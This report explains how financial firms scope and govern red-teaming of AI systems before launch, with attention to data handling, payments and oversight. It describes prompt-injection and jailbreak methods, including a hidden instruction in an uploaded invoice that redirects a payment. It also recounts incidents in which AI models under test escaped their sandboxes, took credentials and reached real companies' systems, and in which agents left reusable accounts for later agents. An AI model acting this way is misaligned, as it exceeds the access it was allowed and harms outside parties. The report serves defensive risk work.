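# Red-teaming AI systems before launch in financial firms: scope, frequency and what counts of vulnerabilities show

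## What AI red-teaming is and how it differs from other tests

AI red-teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system under controlled conditions to find out how people could misuse it and how it can fail. Banks, insurers, asset managers and payment firms do this before they open a system to customers or staff, alongside the tests they have long run on software and statistical models. Senior management receives the results as a list of problems, and often as a number.

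### Where the term comes from

In a military exercise, the red team plays the enemy and tries to defeat its own side's plan, so that the planners learn the plan's weak points before a real opponent does. Computer security borrowed the idea. A security red team tries to break into the organisation that employs it, as an intruder would. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a report based on 26 interviews and on observation at three public red-teaming events, traces AI red-teaming to both the military and the security practice.

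Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, mainly to look for conventional security holes and for inputs that fool classifiers, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). After the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the team focused increasingly on harmful content and on products that connect a language model to databases and other software. By October 2024, it had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products.

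Most later definitions of AI red-teaming draw on the wording of *Executive Order 14110* (2023) in the *Federal Register*. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and it is no longer in force. It defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which testers frequently carry out under controlled conditions and with the system's developers. It adds that this is "most often" done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods, who look for problems such as harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations, and risks from misuse.

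The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this definition extends well beyond security and does not strictly require an attack. Under this wording, a tester who shows that a mortgage chatbot gives worse answers to one group of applicants has red-teamed it, even without posing as an attacker.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records, but its definition is still in use. The US standards agency NIST keeps the first sentence in its glossary, under *artificial intelligence red-teaming*. That entry comes from a NIST publication older than the revocation, so it probably reflects inertia more than fresh endorsement. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office cites the same section of the order in its lexicon but defines the term more loosely, calling it "evolving" and saying it covers "any of a number of specific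 testing exercises". Inconsistent terminology is a wider problem in finance, and the U.S. Treasury gave it as one of the reasons for issuing a lexicon of AI terms for the sector.

For a financial firm, a narrower definition than the order's is more useful: structured testing in which people or programs act as adversaries to find harmful behaviour or security flaws in an AI system. Even this definition doesn't cover everything red teams do. Microsoft's team also plays ordinary users who trigger a failure by accident, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker extracts it.

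### The parts of an AI system, in an invented bank assistant

A hypothetical retail bank is about to launch an assistant in its mobile app. When a customer types a question, the assistant can read that customer's balance and recent transactions, the bank's fee tables and product terms, and documents the customer has uploaded, such as an invoice. It can also prepare a payment by filling in the payee, amount and reference, and the customer then approves the payment with a tap. The bank bought the language model from a supplier and built the rest of the assistant itself.

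A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text is likely to come next. It composes a reply piece by piece, usually with some element of chance, so the same question can get different answers. The assistant's model does not contain this month's fee for a foreign card payment, so the assistant uses retrieval, in which ordinary software searches the document store, picks passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input alongside the customer's question and the bank's standing instructions. Filters called guardrails block or flag certain inputs and outputs, such as a reply that contains another person's account number. The assistant is an agent as well as a chatbot because it can take an action through a software tool, in this case the payment form.

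People often confuse two common attacks on AI systems, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. The attacker is the user, who might coax a bank's assistant into explaining how to split deposits to escape money-laundering checks. In a prompt injection, the attacker places text where the system will read it and treat it as an instruction. The user may well be the victim. For example, a fraudster sends a customer an invoice containing a hidden instruction. The customer uploads the invoice and asks the assistant to pay it, and the assistant prepares a payment to the fraudster's account. The customer still has to approve the payment but has little reason to check the payee shown on the screen.

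The trick can work because the model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's request and the words of the invoice as one run of text, and language models are unreliable at telling which of these they should obey. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the same attack on an assistant that summarises email, where the hidden text arrives in a scammer's message and the assistant outputs a malicious link. They report using attacks of this type in several operations to extract private data. They advise designers to assume that "if an LLM is supplied with untrusted input, it will produce arbitrary output". In their view, filters and better training lower the risk but do not remove it.

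### Model and system, when the model comes from a supplier

The 2023 order described red-teaming as something done to an AI system, which it defined separately from an AI model. A model is a component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. A system is any software, hardware, application or tool that operates wholly or partly using AI.

The difference matters to the invented bank. Its supplier may have red-teamed the model thoroughly and may provide a report that shows, for example, how often the model refused to write a scam letter. But the supplier ran its tests without the bank's payment form, so the report cannot show whether an uploaded invoice can change the payee in that form. The instructions, documents, permissions and payment tool are the bank's own, as is the way they are combined.

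Experience at Microsoft supports this. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that attacks aimed only at a model may not carry over to the finished product, and that testers who ignore input filters, databases and other conventional parts will probably miss important vulnerabilities. In one of their operations, the testers used prompt injections to discover an application's internal functions, used another injection to get a script written that called those functions, and then ran the script to take private user data. A test of the model alone would have missed this attack because it would have included neither the functions nor the user data. The stakes also depend on the use, since a failure matters far more when a model summarises patients' records than when the same model helps with creative writing.

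A bank that buys its model usually cannot inspect the model's internals, but this limits a red team less than one might expect. The mathematically sophisticated attacks in the research literature typically need full access to the model, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple hand-written attacks often work as well or better. Most real attackers will not have full access either.

The first thing to establish about any red-team report is what the team attacked. Hoda Heidari, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, put this question first in a list of criteria at a 2024 workshop. It covers whether the team tested the model alone or the system around it, which version it tested, and which guardrails were in place. The workshop's white paper, Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), also reports that Heidari's group analysed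 six published red-teaming exercises in the technology industry. Most targeted a language model, but they otherwise had little in common. Some teams consisted of subject experts, some of community members, and some of other language models. Some organisations ran a single round, while others ran several and used early results to choose what to test next.

### Four tests that financial firms already run

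**Penetration testing** checks whether someone can get into a particular piece of technology through a technical flaw or a bad setting. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs a more elaborate kind of test for financial firms, describes conventional penetration tests as detailed and useful but often confined to a single system or environment. A pass means that the testers found no hole they could use in the time and with the access they had, or that the firm has closed the ones they found. Penetration testing overlaps with AI red-teaming. In one Microsoft case, an outdated software component in an AI video-processing product let an attacker reach internal resources by uploading a crafted file. The flaw did not involve the language model, and a competent penetration tester could have found it.

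**Threat-led penetration testing** is a more elaborate kind of test. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, defines it as an intelligence-led red-team test of a financial firm's "critical live production systems". It checks whether a capable real-world attacker could reach the firm's critical functions, and whether the firm's defenders would notice and respond. A threat intelligence provider first studies the firm and its likely attackers, which typically takes about four weeks. The testers then have at least twelve weeks to attack, both by deceiving staff and by technical means, while almost nobody in the firm knows about the test. If they get stuck, the few insiders who run the test can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so they can try the later stages of the attack.

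Threat-led testing is the only one of the four that is already called red-teaming, and it is easy to confuse with the AI kind. But AI red-teaming before launch covers one system that customers cannot yet reach, and its developers generally know about the exercise and help with it. A threat-led test has no pass mark either. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the ECB's template for such tests, rules out a "pass or fail" result and says the test should instead give insight into strengths and weaknesses. The authority that oversees the test issues an attestation, which covers whether the firm met the testing requirements, not whether the attackers got in.

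**Independent model validation** comes from credit scoring and risk modelling. It checks whether a model works well enough for the firm's intended use. Under the US Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other banking regulators, validators examine the model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and monitor it afterwards. For a credit model, the comparison could be between predicted and actual defaults. A pass means that the model performs as expected for its stated purpose and that the firm knows the model's limits. The regulators note that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

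Validation mostly concerns how a model behaves on ordinary cases, but an attacker can send unusual ones. A model can handle nearly every request correctly and still fail completely on one that a fraudster spent a week writing, and that failure will barely change its average performance. In the guidance, "model" means a method that produces quantitative estimates, and the regulators left generative and agentic AI outside its scope. A US bank that uses the guidance to validate its assistant is therefore applying it by analogy.

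**Benchmark evaluation** measures how a model scores on a fixed set of tasks, usually in comparison with other models. It is easy to repeat, and every model gets the same tasks. A pass means that the model scored above a chosen threshold on those tasks. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, benchmarks measure kinds of harm that people have already thought of, while red-teaming takes much more human effort but can discover new ones and probe the setting in which the firm will use the system. Later benchmarks can then include what the red team discovers.

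Bodies that write measurement standards also separate red-teaming from benchmarking. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, covers only benchmarks. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of public AI testing bodies, expressly excludes red-teaming from its guidance on evaluations, including automated parts such as checks on whether a model refuses bad requests.

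Applied to the invented bank assistant, the five kinds of test would send people to different places:

| Test | What the testers would examine | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | The app's login, its connections to the bank's servers, and whether one customer's session can open another's account | An invoice that changes the payee while every component works as configured |
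| Model validation | Whether answers about fees and balances match the bank's records over a large sample of normal questions | A rare input that someone built to cause a failure |
| Benchmark evaluation | The supplier's model on a standard set of questions, including requests it should refuse | Anything that depends on the bank's own documents, permissions or payment tool |
| Threat-led test | Whether attackers who imitate a known criminal group can reach the live payment function through staff, suppliers or software | Flaws in the assistant that lie off the chosen attack route, and all flaws before launch |
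| AI red-teaming | Whether messages, uploaded documents or long conversations can make the assistant reveal data, give forbidden advice or prepare a wrong payment | Small, steady inaccuracies that no attacker would bother to exploit |

The bank needs more than one of the tests in this table. Heidari made the general point at the Carnegie Mellon workshop that red-teaming should not replace a full programme of risk management.

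It is harder to say what passing would mean for AI red-teaming than for penetration tests, validation or benchmarks, because the 2023 definition describes a search for flaws and sets no standard that a system could meet. People tend to count what such a search finds. Suppose the board of the invented bank reads, a week before launch, that the red team found eleven vulnerabilities in the assistant and that the developers have fixed nine (both figures invented). The team could have worked for two days or two months, and could have tested the supplier's model alone or the whole assistant with its payment tool switched on. What can a board conclude from the number of vulnerabilities a red team finds?

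## Scope: what a red team is asked to attack

The conclusions the board can draw from eleven vulnerabilities depend first on what the bank let its red team attack. Five choices define this scope: the boundary of the system, the threat model, the tester's access and knowledge, the harms that count, and the environment in which the test runs. The bank should make these choices in writing before testing starts, because a scope written afterwards tends to describe whatever the team had time to test.

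### The five choices

The test's boundary determines which components the team may attack. For the hypothetical bank assistant, the narrowest boundary contains only the supplier's model. Wider boundaries add the bank's instructions and guardrails, then the document store, the payment tool and the app's login, and finally the people who act on what the assistant produces. The team assumes that everything outside the boundary works. If the payment tool is outside, for example, the team assumes it will reject a bad payment, and the team's report to the board should state that assumption.

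A threat model is a written statement of who might attack or misuse the system, with what access, and to what end. Each entry needs to be specific enough to test, such as "a fraudster who can send invoices to our customers and wants their money" rather than just "hackers". The bank might add a customer who wants help hiding where some cash came from, a former partner who still knows the customer's passcode, and a contractor who can edit the bank's product documents. The fraudster never uses the chat window, so a red team that only types into it won't test for that attack.

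Testers can have more access and knowledge than the attackers they imitate. The bank may show them the assistant's standing instructions, the payment tool's specification and the logs, none of which a fraudster would normally see. As with the "leg-up" in threat-led tests, this help makes up for the team having only weeks, when fraudsters can keep trying for years. Testers who can read the instructions will usually find more flaws in a week than testers who have to guess at them, so the count depends on their access as well as on the assistant. Testing with the guardrails off shows what the model can produce, but a failure that appears only then does not show that the product would fail.

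The list of harms determines what testers record. If the bank counts only data leaks and wrong payments, a tester who gets the assistant to recommend a particular fund has nothing to record, although the compliance department would care a great deal. The list also has to settle borderline cases, such as whether a general remark about index funds is investment advice. Bullwinkel and colleagues find harmful content much harder to assess than ordinary security flaws, which testers can usually reproduce, explain and grade easily. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the team may not know how often it would produce one again, why it worked, or which other prompts would have the same effect. People may not even agree that the answer is harmful, so the team needs a detailed policy to judge it by.

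The last choice is the environment. The team can attack the live service or a copy with invented customers, and the copy can be sealed off or connected to the internet and other systems. The choice of environment limits both the damage a test can do and what the team can learn from it.

### Microsoft's scheme, and why to start from the impact

Microsoft's red team describes every vulnerability with the same elements, which it developed over the 80-odd operations mentioned earlier. The system is the model or application under test. The actor is the person the testers imitate. The techniques are the attack methods, which the team matches to public catalogues where it can. The weakness is the flaw that makes the attack possible, the impact is the resulting harm, and the mitigation is whatever reduces the risk.

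In the invoice attack on the invented bank, the actor is a fraudster and the technique is prompt injection through an uploaded document. The weakness is that the model cannot reliably distinguish the customer's request from the text of the invoice. The impact is a payment to the wrong account. Possible mitigations are a payment tool that accepts new payees only when the customer types in the details, and a prominent warning before the first payment to any new account.

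Mitigation is somewhat separate from the rest of the scheme, because Microsoft's red team only identifies risks and leaves the fixes to the product teams. Most of the published case studies end with the impact, but in the video-processing case the product team updated the outdated component and moved it into an isolated environment. Under the scheme, one attack can combine several techniques, exploit several weaknesses and have several impacts, and one weakness can need more than one fix, so an attack doesn't necessarily correspond to a single entry in a list of vulnerabilities.

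Bullwinkel and colleagues advise teams to scope a red-team exercise by starting with possible real-world impacts and then working out how someone could bring them about. This is more likely to produce findings that matter than starting with attack methods, although collections of jailbreaks are easy to find. For example, a bank team that starts with the risk of a customer's money going to the wrong account will soon be looking at invoices and payment forms. If it started with a collection of jailbreaks, it might spend its first week getting the assistant to swear.

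The Microsoft team works out which impacts are plausible by looking at what the system can do and where people will use it. Attackers can exploit a system's abilities. A large model may understand instructions in an encoding that a small model can't read, so trying such attacks on the small model would probably waste time. The larger models in Microsoft's Phi-3 family were generally better at following users' instructions, which makes a model more helpful but may also make it easier to jailbreak.

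The kinds of input a system accepts also matter. In one operation, the team tested a model that takes both text and images. It usually refused to produce illegal content when asked in text, but often complied when the instructions were inside an image. If the invented bank lets customers photograph their invoices, a test that uses only typed messages could miss the assistant's most vulnerable type of input.

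The scope also includes which languages to test. The team tested the Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The later stage of training that teaches the models to refuse had been in English only, but refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. The team did not establish whether refusals also carry over to languages with much less training text, so a bank with many customers who write in such a language would have to include it in the scope.

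Suppose a bank uses the same assistant to explain early-repayment charges to mortgage advisers and, in an app, to customers. The bank should spend more of its testing time on the customer version, even if the two share a model and a document store, because customers, unlike advisers, will not spot a wrong figure.

### Which harms count in finance

General lists of AI harms are a poor fit for a financial firm because they concentrate on problems such as toxic language, stereotypes and misinformation, while much of what a bank or broker must not say is politely worded. To fill this gap, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Bloomberg, the financial data company, drew up a list of 14 categories for investment management and capital markets in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*. They based the list on the rules that apply to investors, brokers and their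 technology suppliers.

Two of the categories are specific to finance. "Financial services impartiality" covers answers that recommend a trade, broker or strategy, forecast a price, or rank investments. "Financial services misconduct" covers using non-public information, telling one market participant about another's activities, and making suggestions that amount to market manipulation or bribery.

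Other categories would appear on many firms' lists: disclosure of confidential information, personal data, defamation, discrimination, offensive language, answers built on a false premise, irrelevant answers, and advice on non-financial matters such as law or medicine. "Social media headline risk" covers material about weapons, self-harm and similar topics that may not break any financial rule but would embarrass the firm. Prompt injection and jailbreaking share a category, although the Bloomberg team acknowledges that they are methods rather than harms. The last two categories cover country-specific rules and product-specific requirements.

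The list changes what counts as a bad answer. A general-purpose chatbot may be allowed to discuss whether to buy a stock-market fund today if it adds a disclaimer, but a broker's chatbot may not be. Conversely, a general filter might block a question about a company's history of child labour, which is an ordinary question for an investment researcher.

Gehrmann and colleagues then tested whether general-purpose guardrails would catch violations of their list. They used 10,400 inputs and 7,340 outputs from four red-teaming events, in which people with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance attacked systems that answer financial questions. At least three trained annotators labelled most of these items, and the majority decided the label. They judged 5,898 of the inputs and 772 of the outputs unsafe.

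The team ran this material through four guardrails: two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, Nvidia's AEGIS and Google's ShieldGemma. It tested each one as supplied and again with the financial categories added to the guardrail's instructions. It also ran 649 ordinary business questions, written by subject experts, to measure how often the guardrails raised false alarms.

| Guardrail | Unsafe inputs caught, as supplied | Unsafe inputs caught, financial categories added | False alarms, as supplied | False alarms, financial categories added |
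|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 0.0% | 32.8% |

As supplied, even the best guardrail missed more than three-quarters of the unsafe inputs, and none caught more than 12% of the unsafe outputs. Adding the financial categories helped ShieldGemma most, but it then flagged almost a third of the ordinary questions, which would make it useless in practice. Much lower false-alarm rates can also be a problem. Gehrmann and colleagues give an example in which one query in 10,000 is malicious and a guardrail wrongly flags 1% of queries. Even if it catches every malicious query, it blocks about 100 harmless queries for each malicious one.

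The guardrails also did badly on some topics their developers had designed them for. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.94 out of 1 on its developers' test data but 0.34 on the Bloomberg team's "headline risk" material. The score reflects both missed violations and false alarms.

These results are for guardrails available by early 2025, and newer ones may do better. The inputs came from people trying to cause trouble, so they were harder than normal traffic. For prompt injection, the team used Llama Guard rather than Meta's separate filter for it, so the low score is weak evidence about dedicated filters. But the experiment gives a bank good reason not to accept a supplier's general safety score as evidence about financial harms, so the bank needs to test the guardrail against its own list of those harms.

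The same data show how scope affects a count. The annotators found 1,687 inputs that attempted prompt injection or jailbreaking and only 10 that involved discrimination. The organisers had not made discrimination a target, and participants were reluctant to try it, so the low count does not show that discrimination was a minor concern in such systems.

A retail bank could not adopt the Bloomberg list unchanged, because Gehrmann and colleagues left out consumer finance, including credit scoring, and covered only harms visible in the content itself. When the invented assistant prepares a payment to a fraudster, it might tell the customer "Your payment is ready to approve", and nothing in that message would trigger a content filter. The bank has to add harmful actions by the system, such as paying the wrong payee or sending a payment without valid approval.

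### The bank assistant, scoped twice

The invented bank could commission either of the following exercises and truthfully tell its board that it had red-teamed the assistant.

| Choice | Narrow scope | Full scope |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The supplier's model, the bank's instructions and the chat window | The same, plus retrieved documents, the payment tool, identity checks and the staff who see the assistant's output |
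| Threat model | A customer who types hostile messages | Also a fraudster who sends invoices, a person holding someone else's unlocked phone, and a contractor who can edit product documents |
| Access and knowledge | What any customer can see | Also the assistant's instructions, the payment tool's specification and the logs |
| Harms | Forbidden or offensive answers | Also wrong payments, leaks between customers, and staff decisions that rest on false information |
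| Environment | A test account with the payment tool switched off | An isolated copy of the whole service, with invented customers and a simulated payment network |

The narrow exercise is quick and cheap, and it allows the team to try thousands of variations on a hostile message. But only the full one can reveal failures like these:

- A hidden instruction in an invoice changes the payee.
- An answer contains a passage from another customer's bank statement, because the retrieval software searches a store that holds everyone's uploads.
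- The assistant accurately repeats a fee table that is out of date or that the contractor has altered. The model has done nothing wrong, so a test of the model would find no fault.
- The approval screen displays the payee's name as the assistant wrote it, not as the receiving bank holds it. The customer's tap is then no protection.
- A person with a borrowed phone types that they have already passed the security check, and the assistant skips it.
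- The guardrail blocks an account number in a chat reply but lets the same number through in the payment reference, which it doesn't inspect.
- The assistant summarises a conversation for the complaints team and includes, as fact, the customer's false claim that the bank promised a refund. An employee pays it.

A wider scope can also make a failure look less serious. Suppose a tester talks the assistant into preparing a payment above the customer's daily limit. In a narrow exercise, this counts as a vulnerability. In a full exercise, the payment system may reject the payment, leaving only a confusing message to the customer. The two exercises' counts therefore measure different things, and the board shouldn't compare them directly.

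The full exercise takes far more work because the payments, fraud and complaints teams have to help build a convincing copy of their part of the service. A reasonable compromise is to run the narrow exercise early, then test the full system along the routes that lead to the worst impacts.

### Realism and isolation

A test that closely resembles live operation reveals more, but it can also do real damage. Several AI developers discovered this in 2026 while testing how well their models can hack. In such tests, a model typically tries to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computers. The developers switch off their products' usual safeguards against misuse because they want to know the most the model can do.

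In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were apparently looking for information that would help them complete their task, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company, adding to worries* (2026).

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations in six runs. In the most serious incident, a model obtained login credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

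The first search missed some transcripts, and a fourth incident was discovered in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's systems (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, CNN). Google confirmed a similar incident in September. Its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May and stopped once it recognised that they were real (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

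The Anthropic, Meta and Google incidents all involved the same outside testing company, Irregular, and in each the model had internet access it was not supposed to have. A source told Sabin that the AI developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. If so, this was partly a failure of scoping, because the two sides understood the environment differently and nobody checked which was right.

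The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its test environment internet access to approximate the conditions a capable human attacker works in. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), though AISI found no evidence that these caused harm. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

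AISI's rate of one run in 12 is far higher than Anthropic's six in 141,006, but the tasks and conditions differed too much for a fair comparison. Anthropic's figure still shows why a very low rate offers little reassurance when testers run the same kind of exercise many thousands of times.

The testers' explanation of the scope to the models was also flawed in these incidents. Anthropic's instructions set no limits on where Claude could look and wrongly stated that it had no internet access. In one of Anthropic's incidents, as in Google's, the fictional target had the same name as a real company.

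Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, testers work in a sealed environment with no internet access, and they must verify the seal before every evaluation. They must tell the model which targets and actions are in and out of scope, and phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions of the environment. They must also confirm that the task is solvable, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the scope. A monitor that has been given the scope must watch each run and, if it detects a breach, alert a person and end the exercise.

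Testing a bank's payment assistant is much less dangerous than asking an unguarded model to hack a company, but the bank's red team may well use an unguarded model as its attacker. Microsoft's open-source testing tool, PyRIT, can use a model with its restrictions removed to try to jailbreak the system under test. A bank that does this has to contain the attacking model as well as the target.

US banks have begun to tighten their own controls, according to Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026), which relies mainly on unnamed sources. No bank had suffered such an incident, but several set up internal teams to check their systems for similar weaknesses. Banks are keeping test environments separate from the systems used for daily operations. They are also limiting which systems agents can reach and how long agents can work, and preventing agents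 from accessing passwords and activity records. Some are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a malfunctioning agent. One source concluded that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from doing something unwanted. Anthropic's new wording is therefore useful, but it can't replace a technical barrier.

Red-teaming in an isolated environment can miss vulnerabilities. A simulated payment network reflects its builders' assumptions about what the real one accepts and rejects, so it can hide errors in those assumptions that a fraudster would exploit. Permissions in a test copy often differ from those in the live service, and invented customers have tidier accounts than real ones. Naresh Raheja, a former official at the US bank regulator OCC, told Reuters that agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing did not reveal. The EU, by contrast, requires threat-led tests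 to use live systems, but human testers control each step of those tests and can stop.

The invented bank should test in a sealed copy whose permissions and settings match the live service as closely as possible. It can then repeat a few harmless checks in the live app, using accounts it owns on both sides of the payment. The scope should list the differences between the copy and the live service, since any of them could have caused the test to miss something.

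### Four cases that strain the definition

A supplier's model that the bank cannot inspect is the easiest of the four. The team treats the model as a sealed component and attacks the system around it. The bank will probably make most of its fixes there anyway. Gehrmann and colleagues note that a firm may find it easier to add guardrails or restrict access to data than to modify a vendor's general-purpose model.

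The bank can't cover flaws in the supplier's own service this way. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite researchers who found that an eavesdropper could reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot. The fault lay in how the replies were transmitted, not in the model, so only a more secure way of transmitting them could solve the problem. A bank's red team would be unlikely to find such a flaw and could not repair it. The scope should list the supplier's service as untested, and the bank should ask the supplier for evidence about it.

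Ordinary users who cause harm without attacking are an exception to the earlier definition, but Microsoft's scheme treats them as another kind of actor. In one operation, the team held long conversations with a chatbot while playing people in distress, including someone grieving and someone who spoke of self-harm. A bank could do the same by playing a customer who has fallen behind on a loan and sounds desperate. This is still red-teaming because the tester is deliberately looking for a failure, even though the customer in the script is not. The threat model should explicitly include such customers, or the team will probably spend its time on fraudsters.

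Unfair treatment of some groups by a credit model is harder to fit into a red team's scope, because it is a pattern across many decisions and one rejected applicant can't prove it. The Microsoft team had the same difficulty when it tested an image generator for gender bias, and its method was closer to measurement than to attack. It wrote prompts that did not specify gender, such as one about a secretary and a boss, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

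For a credit model, the bank's validators are better placed than the red team to measure fairness, since they have the data on past applications and the statistical training. A red team can still help by searching for odd cases, such as two nearly identical applicants who get opposite decisions because of a detail that should not matter. The scope should assign this work explicitly, because each group may otherwise assume that the other is covering fairness.

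The boundary of a test is harder to define when several agents pass work to one another. AISI tested its agents in separate runs, but one agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these. Someone who examined only one run would have missed part of what happened.

Suppose the invented bank replaces its assistant with three agents. The first reads the invoice and writes a summary, the second prepares a payment from the summary, and the third checks the payment for signs of fraud. Each agent might pass its own test with clean inputs. But a hidden instruction in the invoice can survive into the summary, and the payment agent may then follow it because the summary comes from another agent inside the bank. The red team's test therefore has to cover the whole path from where outside text enters to where money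 or data leaves.

Testing every route soon becomes impossible. Ten agents that can all hand work to one another have 90 possible handovers, even before counting longer chains, so the team has to choose the routes that end in a payment or a disclosure. It also needs good records, because without them it may see that a payment went to the wrong account but not which agent made the error. One source told Reuters that banks now need to log which systems an agent accessed, what it did and whether a person approved.

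## Who runs the tests and who can stop a launch

After setting the scope of a red-team exercise, a bank has to decide who runs the tests, who fixes the flaws and who can stop the launch. Banks have long made such decisions about credit models and new products, and some now use the same procedures for AI. *Our Approach to Adopting AI*, which describes Commonwealth Bank of Australia's practice at the end of 2025, presents the bank's AI rules as an addition to its existing risk frameworks.

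### From proposal to release

The invented bank's assistant starts as a request from the payments department. The department fills in an intake form that records what the assistant is for, who will use it, which data and tools it can access, and who supplies the model. The form also names an owner, who is responsible for the assistant from then on. The bank files the form in an inventory of AI systems.

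The risk function then rates the assistant, and the rating determines how much testing it will get. The US bank regulator OCC published a possible method in November 2026. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) is a framework for the regulator's own examiners. Its title is the federal government's new name for artificial intelligence, so it covers ordinary banking chatbots as well as anything more impressive. As Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains, examiners can place each use of AI in one of four tiers after considering seven factors:

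- the consequences of its decisions
- whether anyone can reverse them
- the effect on customers or finances
- the system's autonomy
- the sensitivity of the data
- whether staff can explain the output
- where the system came from

Technical sophistication is not on the list. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (Legal 500, 2026) puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier and messages that an agent sends to customers unprompted in the next. The invented assistant would probably rate high because it reads customers' transactions and prepares payments that are hard to reverse. If the bank later let it send small payments without the customer's approval, it would need a new rating even though the model had not changed.

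The rating memo is also the first document that can end the project. A slide by the consultancy KPMG, in Privacy Security Academy's *Hidden Trust Boundaries in Agentic AI* (2026), shows a process with four risk grades and an explicit "no-go" outcome. A firm that rejects a bad idea at this stage loses a few meetings' time, rather than having to discard a year's work a week before launch in front of the people who did it.

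If the project goes ahead, the developers build the assistant and run their own tests. They check whether it quotes the right fees, whether it can open only the customer's own account, and what happens when the document store is down. They keep a test log that identifies the exact version of the model, instructions and settings.

The red team then attacks that version within the written scope. It records what it tried, including failed attacks, and keeps a register of findings. The developers fix what they can and note which finding each change addresses.

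A repair may block only the tester's exact wording and leave the flaw in place. A tester therefore tries new variations in the retest, and the developers repeat their ordinary tests in case the repair has broken something else. The retest report lists the findings the team could no longer reproduce, though the underlying flaws may remain.

Next, a reviewer from outside the project reads the whole file. The reviewer checks whether the testing matched the risk rating, whether the team tested the version the bank intends to launch, and whether the open findings are as minor as the project team believes. The reviewer then writes a report, usually with conditions.

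The last step is the release gate, where a named person or committee allows the launch, allows it with conditions, or refuses it. Suppose one of the two unrepaired findings in the invented bank's report is that instructions in a photographed invoice can still change the payee. The bank could launch with the payment tool switched off, or accept new payees only when customers type the details themselves. The decision memo should list every open finding, name the person who accepts the risk, and set a date when that acceptance expires.

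Banks may also need these documents after launch. Steptoe advises them to be ready to show examiners how they approved, tested and monitored their more consequential AI systems. It mentions risk assessments, limits on autonomous actions, test results and incident records.

### The three lines of defence and the red team's place in them

Large banks usually divide responsibility for risk among three "lines of defence". The first is the business units and technology teams that build and run a product and own its risks. The second is the risk and compliance functions, which set the rules and challenge the first line's judgement. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

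AI red teams have no obvious place in this arrangement. A team that sits with the developers learns more because it hears about recent changes, can ask why a filter behaves oddly and gets logs the same day. But its manager may also be the person who promised the launch date. Sitting with the developers can also lower the number of vulnerabilities recorded. If a tester mentions a flaw informally and a developer fixes it the same day, it may never enter the register, so the assistant improves but the bank has no evidence that the flaw existed.

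A team in the risk function is freer to report bad news, because its pay and promotion do not depend on the product. But it tends to arrive late, wait for access and spend part of a short exercise learning how the system works. Developers may also tell it only what it asks for.

Internal audit is the most independent of the three, but it is the worst place for a red team because auditors would later have to judge the quality of their own attacks. They are more useful if they check that the bank carried out the exercises it reported, and that the repairs hold for a sample of "closed" findings.

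The best compromise is probably to seat testers near the developers but have them report to the risk or security function. Microsoft separates the people who find flaws from those who fix them, which is compatible with this arrangement. The red team also needs the right to submit its own report at the release gate, without edits by the project team.

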